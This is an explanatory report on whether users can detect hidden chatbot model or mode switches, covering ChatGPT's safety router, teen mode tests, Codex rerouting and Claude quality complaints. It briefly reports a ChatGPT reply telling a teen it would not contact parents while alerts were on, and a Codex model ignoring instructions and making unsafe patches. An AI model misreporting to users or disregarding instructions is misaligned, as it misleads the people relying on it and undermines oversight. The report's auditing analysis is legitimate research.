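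If those results held for Dana's chatbot, comparing one chat from Monday with one from Tuesday would give only modest evidence of a switch, while comparing 50 chats from before the suspected switch with 50 from after it would give strong evidence. But White and colleagues' prompts gave chatbots distinct roles, reply lengths and styles of reasoning, which affect nearly every answer. A teen mode that barely changes the chatbot's help with lesson planning would be harder to detect from chats about lesson planning.

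Detection also depends on how the prompt changes. With labelled conversations from two known versions of a prompt, White and colleagues' classifier could tell the full prompt from a two-sentence summary nearly 99% of the time. Accuracy fell below 80% when the second version was a paraphrase. In the test on unfamiliar prompts, having another model rewrite every reply lowered the area under the curve by 0.10, which suggests that much of the evidence lay in what the chatbot said rather than in its style.

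A change in style can still make a test less accurate. In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of system prompt explained 24.4% of the variation in output across 288,000 replies from four model families. Their test for copied prompts reached an AUROC of 0.876 when the model was the same. But when they added one sentence asking for a formal tone, the score on a task with short, structured answers fell from 0.978 to 0.547, close to guessing. If Dana had recently changed ChatGPT's tone setting, a comparison of old and new chats might detect little besides that change.

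Token counts can reveal added instructions too, because a hidden prompt of fixed length adds the same number of tokens to every request. In Xi's main case, an anonymous model's counts were exactly 75 higher than those of its publicly named version on all four prompts compared, which fits longer hidden instructions. A developer could notice such a shift without reading any replies, but Dana could not do so from the app.

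### What harmless questions can never trigger

Software that requests random strings from Dana's account might detect teen-mode instructions, because those instructions would accompany every message. But these requests, like questions about train times, would never trigger a filter that acts only on love scenes, so a negative result would rule out at most some parts of teen mode.

IRIS's requests for random digits would not reveal safety routing, which diverts messages based on their content. In one of IRIS's tests, the number of strings needed for a typical pair of models doubled each time the diverted share halved, from about 8 strings at 40% to 64 at 5%. OpenAI has estimated that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If a router diverted that share at random and the pattern held, an auditor would need about 6,400 strings. But a safety router would leave all 6,400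 requests with the usual model, and IRIS would correctly identify that model.

Zhang and colleagues discuss a similar problem, in which dishonest resellers might recognise the test requests and send only those to the advertised model. They found that disguising the requests defeats simple filters, but a router that sorts messages by what they ask for remains an open threat to the method. A safety router can have the same effect even if nobody intends to deceive anyone.

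They suggest attaching the request for a random string to a real task, so that the same model writes both. In principle, an auditor could attach such a request to a sensitive message and learn which model had answered it. But the sensitive message could change the string even without a switch. When Zhang and colleagues reworded a request for 16 random symbols, the accuracy of a classifier trained on the original wording fell from almost 100% to 50–75% at identifying which of six models had answered. The auditor would therefore need many answers to the same sensitive message from a known copy of the usual model for comparison.

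A real service may also divert several messages in a row. If one upsetting message makes the next few more likely to go to the substitute, 80 replies provide less evidence than 80 independent draws. Zhang and colleagues simulated this for one pair of models with 30% of requests diverted. The test's power was 1.00 when the service routed each request independently and 0.77 when it routed them in blocks of about 16.

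### Software with a reference copy and a person with a phone

All these tests require a comparison that Dana may be unable to make. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary-looking questions, but the auditor must also run a genuine copy of the model, which is possible with open models but not with access only to ChatGPT. IRIS and KBF can use a trusted online service instead, but someone still has to know that the service is unchanged.

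*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) needs no separate copy because it compares a service with its own past. It searches for prompts to which two short replies are almost equally likely, so a slight change to the model can change which one is more likely. Repeating those prompts later reveals a change at about one-thirtieth of the cost of the next cheapest method with the same access. Dana could apply the same idea by saving replies to a fixed set of questions before the switch and repeating the questions afterward. A difference would show that something had changed, but the cause could be an update for all users.

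Small changes are also harder to detect from ordinary text than from responses to specially chosen prompts. Zhang and colleagues gave a simple classifier natural-language answers from nine companies offering the same model. It identified the right company 13% of the time for one model and 9% for another, when guessing would give 11%. White and colleagues reached 98% accuracy, but they were distinguishing different models, whose text differs more visibly.

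A limited search found no experiment in which researchers secretly changed the model or persona behind a chatbot and measured whether ordinary users noticed. The nearest studies ask people to tell machine-written text from human writing. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 participants could not reliably distinguish human-written news articles from those written by any of six models. Participants made only about two judgements each on average, so they had little chance to become familiar with a particular model. Someone who uses the same chatbot every day may notice a change that a new user would miss.

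In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), 251 people tried to tell real online discussions from AI-generated ones. They did worse when Llama 3 wrote the imitation than when GPT-4o did, so differences between models can affect what readers notice. But these readers saw a real and an artificial discussion side by side, while a user whose chatbot changes overnight has to compare its new replies with their memory of earlier ones.

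Familiarity seems to help language models recognize text from other models. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) tested whether models could identify another model's family from its answers. Most struggled with families other than their own but did moderately well with GPT models, probably because their training data contained so much GPT-written text. Long-term users plausibly have a similar advantage, but its size can't be estimated from this evidence.

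To measure directly whether users notice a silent switch, researchers could recruit regular users who agree to possible unannounced changes, switch the mode for a random half, and ask everyone each day whether the chatbot seems different. The share of switched users who report a change would be the detection rate, and the share of the others who do so would be the false-alarm rate. Including both harmless and sensitive tasks would show whether people notice a new tone in everyday chats or only the first refusal. The study would need adult volunteers and simulated crises, because hiding a change in support from someone in real distress could do harm.

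## How users discovered hidden switches in deployed chatbots

Users have found hidden switches in deployed chatbots without labelled samples or a reference copy of the model. In the two clearest cases, both at OpenAI, a user proved the switch by finding another model's name in technical records. In a third case, users of Anthropic's Claude noticed real changes but often got the cause wrong.

### ChatGPT's safety router, September 2025

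OpenAI announced on 2 September 2025 that it planned to route sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model. The announcement did not include a start date or a plan to tell users when a switch happened.

On 27 September, a user of the social network X published records showing that gpt-5-chat-safety, a model OpenAI had not publicly mentioned, had answered messages meant for other models. Its name suggested a chat model, not the reasoning model OpenAI had announced. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that other users had found the same thing. A second model, gpt-5-a-t-mini, seemed to handle messages that might be asking for something illegal.

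Turley said in a 28 September response, reproduced by Willison, that ChatGPT might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", a category far broader than acute distress. He also said that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

Asking ChatGPT which model it is helps only users who already suspect a switch, and even they may get a misleading answer. The router picks a model for each message, and the question "Which model are you?" has no emotional content, so the user's chosen model may answer and correctly name itself even though a different model wrote the previous reply. Turley did not say whether ChatGPT could identify the model behind an earlier reply. Users could reduce the problem by including the question in the emotional message, so that the same model answers both.

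Many paying users were angry. Nield reported in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* that they could not turn the routing off or easily tell when it happened. In the OpenAI forum post *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a subscriber wrote that they had chosen GPT-4o but got only basic answers well into a discussion, and that ChatGPT refused to comment on their appearance in a photo. OpenAI's support staff attributed this to a test of safety routing.

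The subscriber suspected a bug because the chat seemed to stay on the restricted model whatever they talked about, which does not fit Turley's description of temporary switches. A bug could explain this, but so could a router that takes the whole conversation into account, since an early emotional message might then affect the routing of later ones. The subscriber had no way to tell which explanation was right.

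### What the Lex analysis shows

The best-known user analysis, Lex's *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (2025), appeared on the same day as Turley's statement. Lex examined 48 exchanges with ChatGPT and published the raw data. The evidence came from three fields in the metadata, the technical information that accompanies a reply. One field showed that an "auto-switcher" was enabled. Another listed the auto-switcher as the "race winner", which Lex took to mean that it had changed the model. The third listed gpt-5-chat-safety as the model that answered.

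The user in these exchanges had given ChatGPT a persona called Nexus. In one exchange, the safety model answered a message that only expressed pleasure at something Nexus had written. In another, it answered a question about how Nexus's view differed from the language model's own. Lex also compared two requests to shorten an earlier reply. GPT-5 answered the plain request, and the safety model answered the one that began with praise and addressed Nexus by name.

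These records are good evidence that a switch occurred and that the safety model sometimes answered messages with no sign of distress. They are weaker evidence about what triggered the switch. The two requests differ in more than one way, because one contains both praise and a name, and the rest of the wording also differs slightly. Lex does not show that the two requests followed the same earlier conversation, which the router may also have considered.

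Lex reports no repeated trials either. If the router had diverted one of the two requests for reasons unrelated to their wording, there was a one in two chance that it would be the affectionate one. If Lex had sent each version five times in new chats, and the router had diverted five of the ten requests at random, the chance that all five would be affectionate would have been only 1 in 252.

Lex concludes that any message with emotional or persona-related content triggers the router. To test this, Lex would have needed to count the emotional messages that the router didn't send to the safety model. Lex instead looked for what the messages that reached the safety model had in common, which can't show that those shared features triggered the router. The sample also covers only one user and one persona, so it can't show how the router treated people who used ChatGPT in other ways.

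A language model, DeepSeek V3.1, parsed the data. This matters little for the model names, which anyone can check in the raw records, but more for the explanations of why each message triggered the router. Lex presents these explanations under the heading "Classifier Analysis", but they are interpretations of the messages made without access to OpenAI's classifier.

The data cannot support Lex's conclusions about OpenAI's intentions. Lex argues that the router's real purpose was to police users' relationships with the chatbot, and that OpenAI offered acute distress as an excuse after users found out. But a router built only to catch acute distress could produce similar records. About 96% of the messages flagged by the hypothetical detector described earlier would be harmless, even if its designers cared only about suicide. Lex also treats acute distress as the limit of OpenAI's announced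 policy, but the announcement gave it as an example. Still, few readers of the announcement would have expected a compliment to switch them to another model.

### Why metadata settled the matter

Suppose a substitute model writes 1% of the replies a user receives and is twice as likely as the usual model to reply coldly. If a reply is cold, the probability that the substitute wrote it rises to only about 2%. Suppose also that the metadata always list the substitute when it answers, and wrongly list it for one in every 1,000 other replies. If the metadata list the substitute, the probability that it wrote the reply rises to about 91%.

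Tone became an even less reliable sign of a switch within a week of Turley's statement. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI released the update to ChatGPT's handling of distress on 3 October. After that, a newly sympathetic reply could easily come from the default model.

Some users still reached confident conclusions from impressions. *GPT-5 Auto Router*, a forum post, described changes in ChatGPT's depth of reasoning, recall and caution, and concluded that it had switched to a smaller model, Mini. The user had no log to confirm this and left the date of the incident blank, so others could not compare it with known updates. *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o* had firmer evidence because the app displayed the label "GPT-5 used", though the label did not explain the substitution.

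Usage totals can also be misread, because they may include a small model that does background work, such as naming a chat, and never writes a reply. In *Why Is GPT-5.4 Mini Showing Up in My Codex Usage?*, users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, discussed finding models they had not selected in their usage data. Lex's evidence was stronger because each record linked a model to a particular reply.

A chatbot's statements about itself are a poor substitute for metadata. In the same discussion, one user asked for the "knowledge cutoff" in the model's instructions, the date when its training data end. The user reported that both models tested answered June 2024, so the answer could not show which one was responding.

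Even an accurate model name in a reply's metadata reveals a switch only when the model changes. The same model can keep answering in teen mode, so a user who checked every reply could see the same name before and after the switch. The method that exposed the safety router might therefore miss an account-level switch into teen mode, unless OpenAI also included the mode in the metadata.

### A Codex user and the logs, February 2026

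A Codex user wrote in *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a post on the technology forum Hacker News, that they had been working with GPT-5.3-Codex since the morning. In the afternoon it suddenly became much slower and felt very different, so they turned on detailed logging. Within a day they had found an entry, dated 12 February 2026, that listed GPT-5.2 as the model that had answered.

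The slowness alone would have been weak evidence. In another forum discussion, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user estimated that the new model was about three times slower than GPT-5.2-Codex and wondered whether heavy demand was responsible. A reader of that estimate might have expected a switch to an older model to make Codex faster.

OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes classifiers that look for suspicious cybersecurity activity and send high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable at cybersecurity work. The company expected this to affect a very small share of traffic but warned that the classifiers would sometimes flag legitimate work. Users could regain access to the newer model by verifying their identity.

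A week before the log entry, OpenAI launched the model and published its system card, a safety report that includes test results for the monitor behind this routing. On deliberately difficult examples, the monitor caught 77.8% of the high-risk or harmful user prompts, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were actually high-risk or harmful. For the model's replies, only 24.1% of flags were correct. OpenAI accepted many false alarms to catch more dangerous activity. The rates could be higher or lower in ordinary use, where most coding requests are easier to classify but far fewer are dangerous.

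These documents make it plausible, but don't prove, that the user experienced a false alarm. A commenter in the online discussion attributed the episode to a bug that had flagged innocent users and had since disappeared. *Cyber Safety* acknowledges false positives but mentions no such bug. The user also reported being rerouted again after verifying their identity, which should have restored access. The log could show which model answered, but not why the switch happened again.

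As with ChatGPT's router, OpenAI had disclosed the policy before the user discovered the switch, but the user received no notice when it happened. When OpenAI published its explanation, only the latest test version of Codex's command-line program displayed a message about rerouting, and the company planned to add one elsewhere within days. The logs already contained the model's name, but a user would look there only after becoming suspicious.

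The Codex switch may also have been easier to notice because it lasted longer. OpenAI was using account-level checks at the time, and planned to move to checks on individual requests in most cases. A programmer switched to a weaker model for an afternoon could compare many of its replies with the morning's. If the switch affected only one request in fifty, the programmer would see far fewer of the weaker model's replies and be less likely to notice the change.

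The user later claimed to recognise the substitute quickly because the difference was obvious. That is believable, since the user could have learned from the logs what each model felt like, but the post includes no count of wrong guesses. The user could have tested the claim by writing down a guess before each check of the log, including on days when nothing seemed wrong. If the two models were equally likely to answer, ten correct guesses in a row would happen by luck only about once in 1,000 tries.

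### Complaints about Claude, spring 2026

In the spring of 2026, many users complained that Claude had become worse, especially in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* described users exchanging anecdotes, test results and side-by-side answers. Many suspected that Anthropic had deliberately weakened Claude to save money or free computing power for Mythos, a stronger model it was testing. Anthropic said it had changed the default level of reasoning, but denied doing so because of computing shortages or Mythos. Axios also mentioned that Claude might be the same and users might have grown used to it and become harder to impress.

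In late April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes:

| Dates in 2026 | What changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Users found Claude less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April | After a session had been idle for an hour, a bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning | Claude became forgetful and repetitive, and chose odd tools |
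| 16 April to 20 April | New instructions limited the length of Claude's messages | Coding quality fell, by 3% on one internal test |

The users were right that something had changed, so habituation cannot be the whole explanation. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints reflected real problems in the software and instructions around the models, not in the models themselves.

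The users were less accurate about the cause. Anthropic denied ever intentionally degrading its models, and nothing in its account suggests that it moved computing power to Mythos, though it is the only source for its own motives. Users who suspected it of trying to use fewer resources were closer to the truth. It lowered the reasoning effort mainly to reduce delays, and designed the other two changes to cut how much text Claude processed or wrote. It had told users in the product about the lower effort setting, but most kept the new default.

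The bug could easily have looked like a switch aimed at particular users. A programmer who left Claude Code open during a long lunch might return to find it forgetful, while a colleague who started a new session and sent the same request would see no problem. Comparing accounts would help Dana rule out an update for everyone, but here it would suggest that Anthropic had singled out the programmer. Starting a new session would be a better test, because the bug affected only sessions that had been idle.

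Even with access to its own code, Anthropic needed more than a week to confirm the bug's cause once it began investigating. Its staff could not at first distinguish the early complaints from normal variation in feedback, and its internal tests did not reproduce the problems. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce, one of them by hiding it in most command-line sessions. InfoQ (2026) also reported that staff had been using different versions of Claude Code from the public.

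The third change shows how little a single user can learn from average performance. Suppose the 3% drop meant that Claude's success rate fell from 80% to 77%. A tester would need roughly 2,900 tasks under each set of instructions to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop with a standard statistical test. Someone who completed 20 tasks a day would have finished only 80 in the four days before Anthropic reversed the change. A user might still notice the shorter messages or a much larger effect on one kind of task.

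One user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls, which are actions such as opening or editing a file. According to InfoQ, the audit found that Claude had shifted from researching problems first to editing files first, and that its reasoning had become measurably shallower. Anthropic's explanation did not confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms matched closely. Counting actions over many sessions protects against selective memory, but it cannot rule out that the tasks changed over the same period or show why the company changed its product.

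Another user separated the change from its cause more carefully. In *Codex has recently started ignoring instructions and making unsafe patches*, the user was sure that GPT-5.4 had become harder to control and found that GPT-5.5 behaved normally on the same project. They listed a faulty update, a routing problem and a change in the model's behaviour as possible causes, but did not claim to know which was right.

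### The switches that nobody reports

People who don't notice a switch don't post about it, so user reports cannot show how often switches go undetected. If 1,000 people correctly report that a chatbot switched models, there might have been 10,000 affected users, of whom one in ten noticed and posted, or a million, of whom one in 1,000 did. Some actual reports may also come from people whose chatbot never switched, since long runs of odd replies sometimes happen by chance.

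The people who report switches are also unusual. Lex's user had a named persona and would have been quick to notice changes in its manner. The Codex user knew how to turn on detailed logs, and Laurenzo could analyse thousands of files. These cases show that a skilled or attentive user can find some switches, but they are weak evidence about whether someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a week would notice one.

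Reports about crisis mode probably also exaggerate how often it misjudges people. Someone whose cheerful message is sent to a safety model has something puzzling to report and may have the energy to investigate, while someone who has just written about suicide is less likely to inspect the metadata or publish the conversation. Suppose a router diverts 10,000 users, 1,000 of them wrongly. If 10% of the wrongly diverted users complain publicly and 0.5% of the others do, there will be 100 complaints about mistakes and 45 about correct decisions. More than two thirds of the complaints would then involve a mistake, compared with a tenth of the diversions.

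One verified report is still enough to prove that a switch exists, and it makes the next discovery easier. After 27 September, ChatGPT users knew which model name to look for and could check their own records without first noticing a strange tone. The post on X came 25 days after OpenAI's announcement, but OpenAI did not say which day it began the tests, so it is hard to measure how long the switch went undiscovered. Some users may have received replies from the safety model for days before anyone looked.

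A company can count how often its chatbot switches modes, but it cannot tell from complaints how many switches went unnoticed, because many people who notice a change never mention it. It would have to directly ask both users whose chatbot switched and users whose chatbot did not, as in the experiment proposed earlier.

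## What tests with teen and adult accounts found

Testers who open an account with a teenager's date of birth know which mode should apply, so they don't have to guess as Dana does. In the largest published test of this kind, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens. The replies changed a great deal, but the test compared two versions of the teen product and its adult accounts never switched, so it didn't measure the change Dana would see.

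### What changed on teen accounts after the launch

Common Sense Media was already testing ChatGPT when OpenAI announced the new features on 18 August 2026. It ran about half of its prompts between 13 July and 17 August and the rest between 25 August and 28 September. The first round used paid accounts registered to 13- and 17-year-olds. The second added free accounts, other teen ages and several accounts registered to 19-year-olds.

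The prompts included 390 about mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists judged in advance that 201 of these warranted a crisis resource. Testers sent those 201 prompts from 13-year-olds' accounts in both rounds and recorded whether each reply named a helpline, referred the teen to a professional or suggested telling a trusted adult.

A regular user could have noticed several differences. Replies became about half as long. Before the launch, virtually all replies to the 201 prompts contained a question, usually a safety check such as whether the teen felt faint, but only 13% did afterwards. The share naming a helpline fell from 33% to 23%, and the share with urgent phrases such as "right now" or "call 911" fell from 88% to 78%. The share encouraging the teen to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%.

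Contrary to what a user would expect from a teen mode, the shorter replies were harder to read, moving from about an eighth-grade level to nearly a tenth-grade level on matched prompts. ChatGPT's friendly manner, which OpenAI had promised to restrain, hardly changed. On 168 prompts that tested whether replies suited a teenager's development, most replies were functionally identical in the two rounds and several were almost word for word the same, so a teen who mainly chatted about hobbies could easily have missed the launch.

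The homework reminder was much easier to see. After the launch, it appeared in 91% of homework tests with Study mode off, yet ChatGPT completed all 80 assignments, up from about 80% of them before. Protection has to leave some sign in the replies, as the earlier bound shows, but a visible sign doesn't guarantee protection, and this reminder didn't stop ChatGPT from doing the homework. Break reminders were rare. Testers saw only two in nearly 2,000 prompts, both in chats of more than 150 messages, so a user who never sees one can conclude almost nothing from its absence.

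### How much a helpline reveals

How strongly a helpline suggests a switch in mode depends heavily on the topic. The percentages below come from Common Sense Media, and the likelihood ratios are calculated from them.

| Topic of prompt | Helpline before launch | Helpline after launch | A helpline favours | No helpline favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 201 prompts | 33% | 23% | Earlier version, 1.4 to 1 | Later version, 1.1 to 1 |
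| Depression | 63% | 3% | Earlier version, 21 to 1 | Later version, 2.6 to 1 |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% | Earlier version, 2 to 1 | Later version, 1.9 to 1 |
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% | Earlier version, 1.1 to 1 | Later version, 1.9 to 1 |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% | Later version, 14.5 to 1 | Earlier version, 2.3 to 1 |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% | No data | Neither |

If the two versions were equally likely at the start, a helpline in reply to a depression prompt would raise the probability of the earlier version to about 95%. With a prompt picked at random from the 201, a helpline would raise it only to 59%. On substance use, a helpline makes the later version more likely, so someone who had learned from chats about depression to associate helplines with the earlier version would draw the wrong conclusion from a chat about drugs.

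The ratio of 21 to 1 is also imprecise. If the 3% was a single reply, a second such reply would have halved the ratio. The evidence for the overall fall is stronger but not conclusive. If each of the 201 prompts received one reply per round, chance alone would produce a gap of ten percentage points or more in about one of every 40 comparisons.

A missing question was a better sign of the later version than a missing helpline. If 2% of the earlier replies had contained no question, such replies would be more than 40 times as common in the later version, where they made up 87%. The exact ratio is unknown because Common Sense Media says only that "virtually all" of the earlier replies contained a question. The user would also have to look for actual questions, because ChatGPT still ended some crisis replies with offers of further help, such as working out what healthy eating looks like. Someone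 who noticed only whether ChatGPT invited them to keep talking might have sensed no difference.

A referral also doesn't show that the chatbot has classified someone as being in crisis. The psychiatrists decided that none of the 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) called for a crisis resource, but ChatGPT gave a resource in reply to 27 of them (90%), compared with 74% of the 201 prompts that did call for one after the launch. Some of the 27 may not have been helplines, because Common Sense Media also counts named types of professional and general medical services as resources. A teen who asked about trouble concentrating and got a referral would have no good reason to think that crisis mode was on.

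### Why the comparison does not isolate teen mode

Both rounds used teen accounts, and OpenAI already applied protections for under-18s before August. The 21-to-1 ratio therefore helps distinguish July's ChatGPT from September's on a 13-year-old's account, but it doesn't help Dana tell adult mode from teen mode. If adult accounts also stopped naming helplines in reply to depression prompts, a missing helpline would not be evidence of a switch.

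Common Sense Media acknowledges that a change in the model between July and September could explain some of the differences. The accounts' histories may matter too, because testers left memory on and used additional accounts in the second round. In one crisis conversation, ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two replies the tester preferred, saying this was feedback on a new version, so OpenAI was evidently experimenting on at least one of the test accounts.

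Testing adult accounts in both rounds could have separated these causes. If, for example, the helpline rate on adult accounts had fallen from 35% to 26% over the same weeks, something that affected everyone would probably have caused nine of the ten points lost on teen accounts, and the launch only one. If the adult rate had stayed at 35%, the launch would be the likely cause of the whole fall. Common Sense Media had accounts registered to 19-year-olds in the second round, but it used them to test age prediction and published no helpline or question rates for them.

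The testers could not tell accounts registered to 13-year-olds from those registered to 17-year-olds by language, complexity or topics. This fits OpenAI's two age categories, under 18 and 18 or over, and means that a user in teen mode can't work out from the replies whether the system takes them for 13 or 17. In Study mode, a pop-up offering to show the answer appeared in 43% of replies to the 13-year-old's account and 90% of replies to the 17-year-old's. A user could wrongly take this as a sign of the age the system has assigned them, but age may not be the reason for the difference, because the younger account had a linked parent who had scheduled Study mode, while the older one had no linked parent and the mode was turned on by hand.

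Common Sense Media is not a neutral observer, since it rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for under-18s and urged OpenAI to keep teens off it. It also has a financial tie to OpenAI's charitable arm, the OpenAI Foundation, which helps fund the Institute, according to Business Today's *ChatGPT for teens may not be as safe as parents think*. Neither fact makes the counts wrong, and OpenAI reviewed a draft for factual errors. But Common Sense Media did not calculate how often its scorers agreed, which matters more for judgements of tone than for whether a reply named a helpline.

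### Alerts that the teen cannot see

The testers controlled the parents' accounts as well as the teens', so they could check for parent alerts, which don't show in the chat. They created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent, and held conversations that explicitly mentioned suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and no parent received an alert. In the longer tests, which ran for weeks, parents received four alerts. Before the launch, one arrived three hours after the first crisis-level message and another arrived three days after. The two alerts sent after the launch arrived within an hour.

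OpenAI disputes this part of the assessment. KJZZ's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026) reports that a company spokesperson had serious concerns about the method, especially for parental alerts, because a new link between accounts takes several hours to become active. Common Sense Media replied that it had kept some accounts linked for longer than the roughly three hours required. It didn't say how many, so it is hard to know how much of the result still holds.

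In another test, ChatGPT told a teen that it would not contact their parents, although alerts were turned on for that account. This may be true of the model itself, since a separate system and human reviewers handle the alerts. But a teen who relied on the statement would have been wrong about who might learn of the conversation.

### Adult accounts that never switched

To test age prediction, testers wrote as young teenagers from several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They sent 982 prompts, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users*. They spread these over seven days and more than 160 new chats, both during and after school hours. They mentioned puberty, locker combinations, middle-school homework and needing their parents for lifts. Eventually they said outright that they were 13.

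Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, quotes a ChatGPT reply that reflected the age given, discussing how differently people develop at 13. But the accounts stayed in adult mode, and ChatGPT didn't add safeguards, restrict features or ask to verify age.

Each account could switch into teen mode only once, so the strength of this result depends mainly on the number of accounts, not on the 982 prompts. The assessment says only that there were several accounts. If there were five, a system that moved 40% of such users into teen mode within a week would still leave all five unmoved about 8% of the time. The test therefore makes a fast and reliable switch very unlikely but can't rule out a slow or unreliable one.

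A week may also be too short for a system that looks at patterns of use over time. Fowler objects that seven days is a long time for a child to go without protection, which is a fair criticism of the product but doesn't show what would have happened later. Testers also can't tell whether OpenAI's software had confidently classed them as adults or had not yet made a prediction. A confident error would be more worrying, since OpenAI says it applies the under-18 safeguards when it is unsure.

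For Dana, the result is mild evidence against a switch. The testers gave much stronger hints of being under 18 than a trainee teacher's lesson plans would, but their accounts stayed in adult mode. However, Dana's account has a different history, and the test didn't measure how often the system misclassifies real adults.

### Why a reply that fits a child's age proves little

Age-aware replies could mislead parents on other chatbots too. For *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats*, Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues (2026) ran 1,050 automated chats with ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity without logging in. Some messages stated a child's age or school grade, while others only hinted at it, for example by mentioning a children's television programme. After each message, the researchers asked the chatbot to guess the user's age.

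When the messages stated a child's age, the chatbots identified the user as under 13 in 93–99% of checks. They did so only 19% of the time after a single hint, and 42% of the time after six hints in the same chat. None of the chatbots blocked a user they had identified as under 13, although the companies' policies barred children that young, except on Google accounts supervised by a parent.

The chatbots also used childish language, such as slang and emojis, in 27% to 33% of replies to the child personas, compared with at most 5% of replies to teen and adult personas. A childish reply is therefore good evidence that the model has detected signs of a young user, but no evidence that the company has restricted the account.

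Asking the chatbot to guess the user's age isn't a reliable way to detect a switch. In the tests with a five-year-old persona, Meta AI wrote childishly from early in the chat but guessed that the user was over 20 until the persona stated its age. ChatGPT once accepted a birth date in 2020 and then insisted that the user was 16. Figueira and colleagues suspect that the chatbots are wilfully ignorant of children's ages, but bad arithmetic or training that discourages guessing about children could produce similar answers. Whatever the cause, the guess is generated text and may be unrelated to the category stored for the account.

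The audit tested whether chatbots block young children, so it is weaker evidence about teen mode. Its final check in each chat was a request for a short poem about dogs, which would reveal a block but not a filter on sexual or violent content. The users also had no accounts to switch, and OpenAI already applies stricter filters to logged-out users.

Replies can become less protective when a user seems young. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) compared how models treated teen and adult personas. On emotional dependence, the models showed the desired behaviour 66.7% of the time with adults and 58.9% with teens. They were also 26.7 percentage points less likely to give teens small steps to try on their own. If ChatGPT behaves like these models, sounding young would not explain why it suggested that Dana work through the worksheet step by step, so that reply would be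 slightly better evidence of a real change in mode.

### How companion chatbots respond to age and distress

In *When Chatbots Accommodate*, Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026) audited about 47,000 turns of conversation between real users and GPT-4.1, Character.AI or Replika. They classified users' messages by type, such as distress with an outside cause, distress from within and requests for help, and did the same for the chatbots' replies, with types such as advice, follow-up questions and referrals. They then estimated how likely each type of reply was after each type of message.

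All the users in Chu and colleagues' audit were adults, aged 18 to 76, so it can't show how these chatbots treat minors. The differences between age groups didn't rise or fall steadily with age. When users asked GPT-4.1 for help, those aged 28 to 36 were about 28 percentage points less likely to get advice than younger users and 30 points less likely than older ones. The researchers treat these comparisons as exploratory. On Character.AI and Replika, the content of the conversation affected the replies more than the user's age or gender did.

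The findings on distress matter more for detecting a switch. In one part of the data, 110 people talked weekly for four weeks to a GPT-4.1 chatbot that had minimal instructions and remembered earlier sessions. When they expressed internal distress, the probability that the chatbot would ask a follow-up question fell by about eight percentage points a week, while the probability that it would set a boundary, push back or refer them elsewhere rose by nearly four. The mix of message types didn't detectably change over the four weeks, although people may have disclosed more within each type.

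A user who noticed fewer questions and more referrals could easily suspect crisis mode, but nothing in the study's design called for a change of mode. The speed of the change can help distinguish a mode switch from drift. If the share of replies with questions drifted down by eight percentage points a week, it would fall from, say, 60% to 36% by the fourth week. On the teen accounts, questions went from nearly all replies to 13% between two rounds of testing only weeks apart. Drift at that rate can't explain so large a fall.

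### The comparison that is still missing

We found no published test that sent the same prompts at the same time to adult and teen accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI or Character.AI and reported the difference. Many testers have run only the teen half of this comparison. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI in 2025, using teen accounts where the companies offered them. ParentsTogether Action (2025) used accounts registered to children on Character.AI and logged 58 harmful exchanges related to mental health. The Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN tested ten chatbots with accounts for 13-year-olds, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. These tests can show that teen accounts receive harmful answers, but not whether adult accounts would have received the same ones.

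Even a large test can't show how teen and adult answers differ if it leaves out adult accounts. The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI* describes contractors who posed as minors and sent more than 45,000 prompts to rival chatbots in one round, copying the replies into spreadsheets. TechRadar's *I asked ChatGPT if I should get Botox* covers only the adult side. Its journalist put teenagers' questions to an account registered as 18 but could not compare the answers with teen mode, which had not reached the journalist's region.

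Mock and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of a teen mode, because they ran the same scenarios with and without a teen-aware prompt based on OpenAI's published principles. But they tested the models through developer access, without the real product's classifiers and account settings. Their results also show why a user needs a baseline for the particular chatbot. GPT-6.1 Sol failed 14.0% of the safety criteria without the prompt, while Gemini 3.6 Flash failed 43.6% with it. Someone who moved from one to the other and judged the mode by how careful the replies seemed would wrongly conclude that only GPT-6.1 Sol had the teen prompt.

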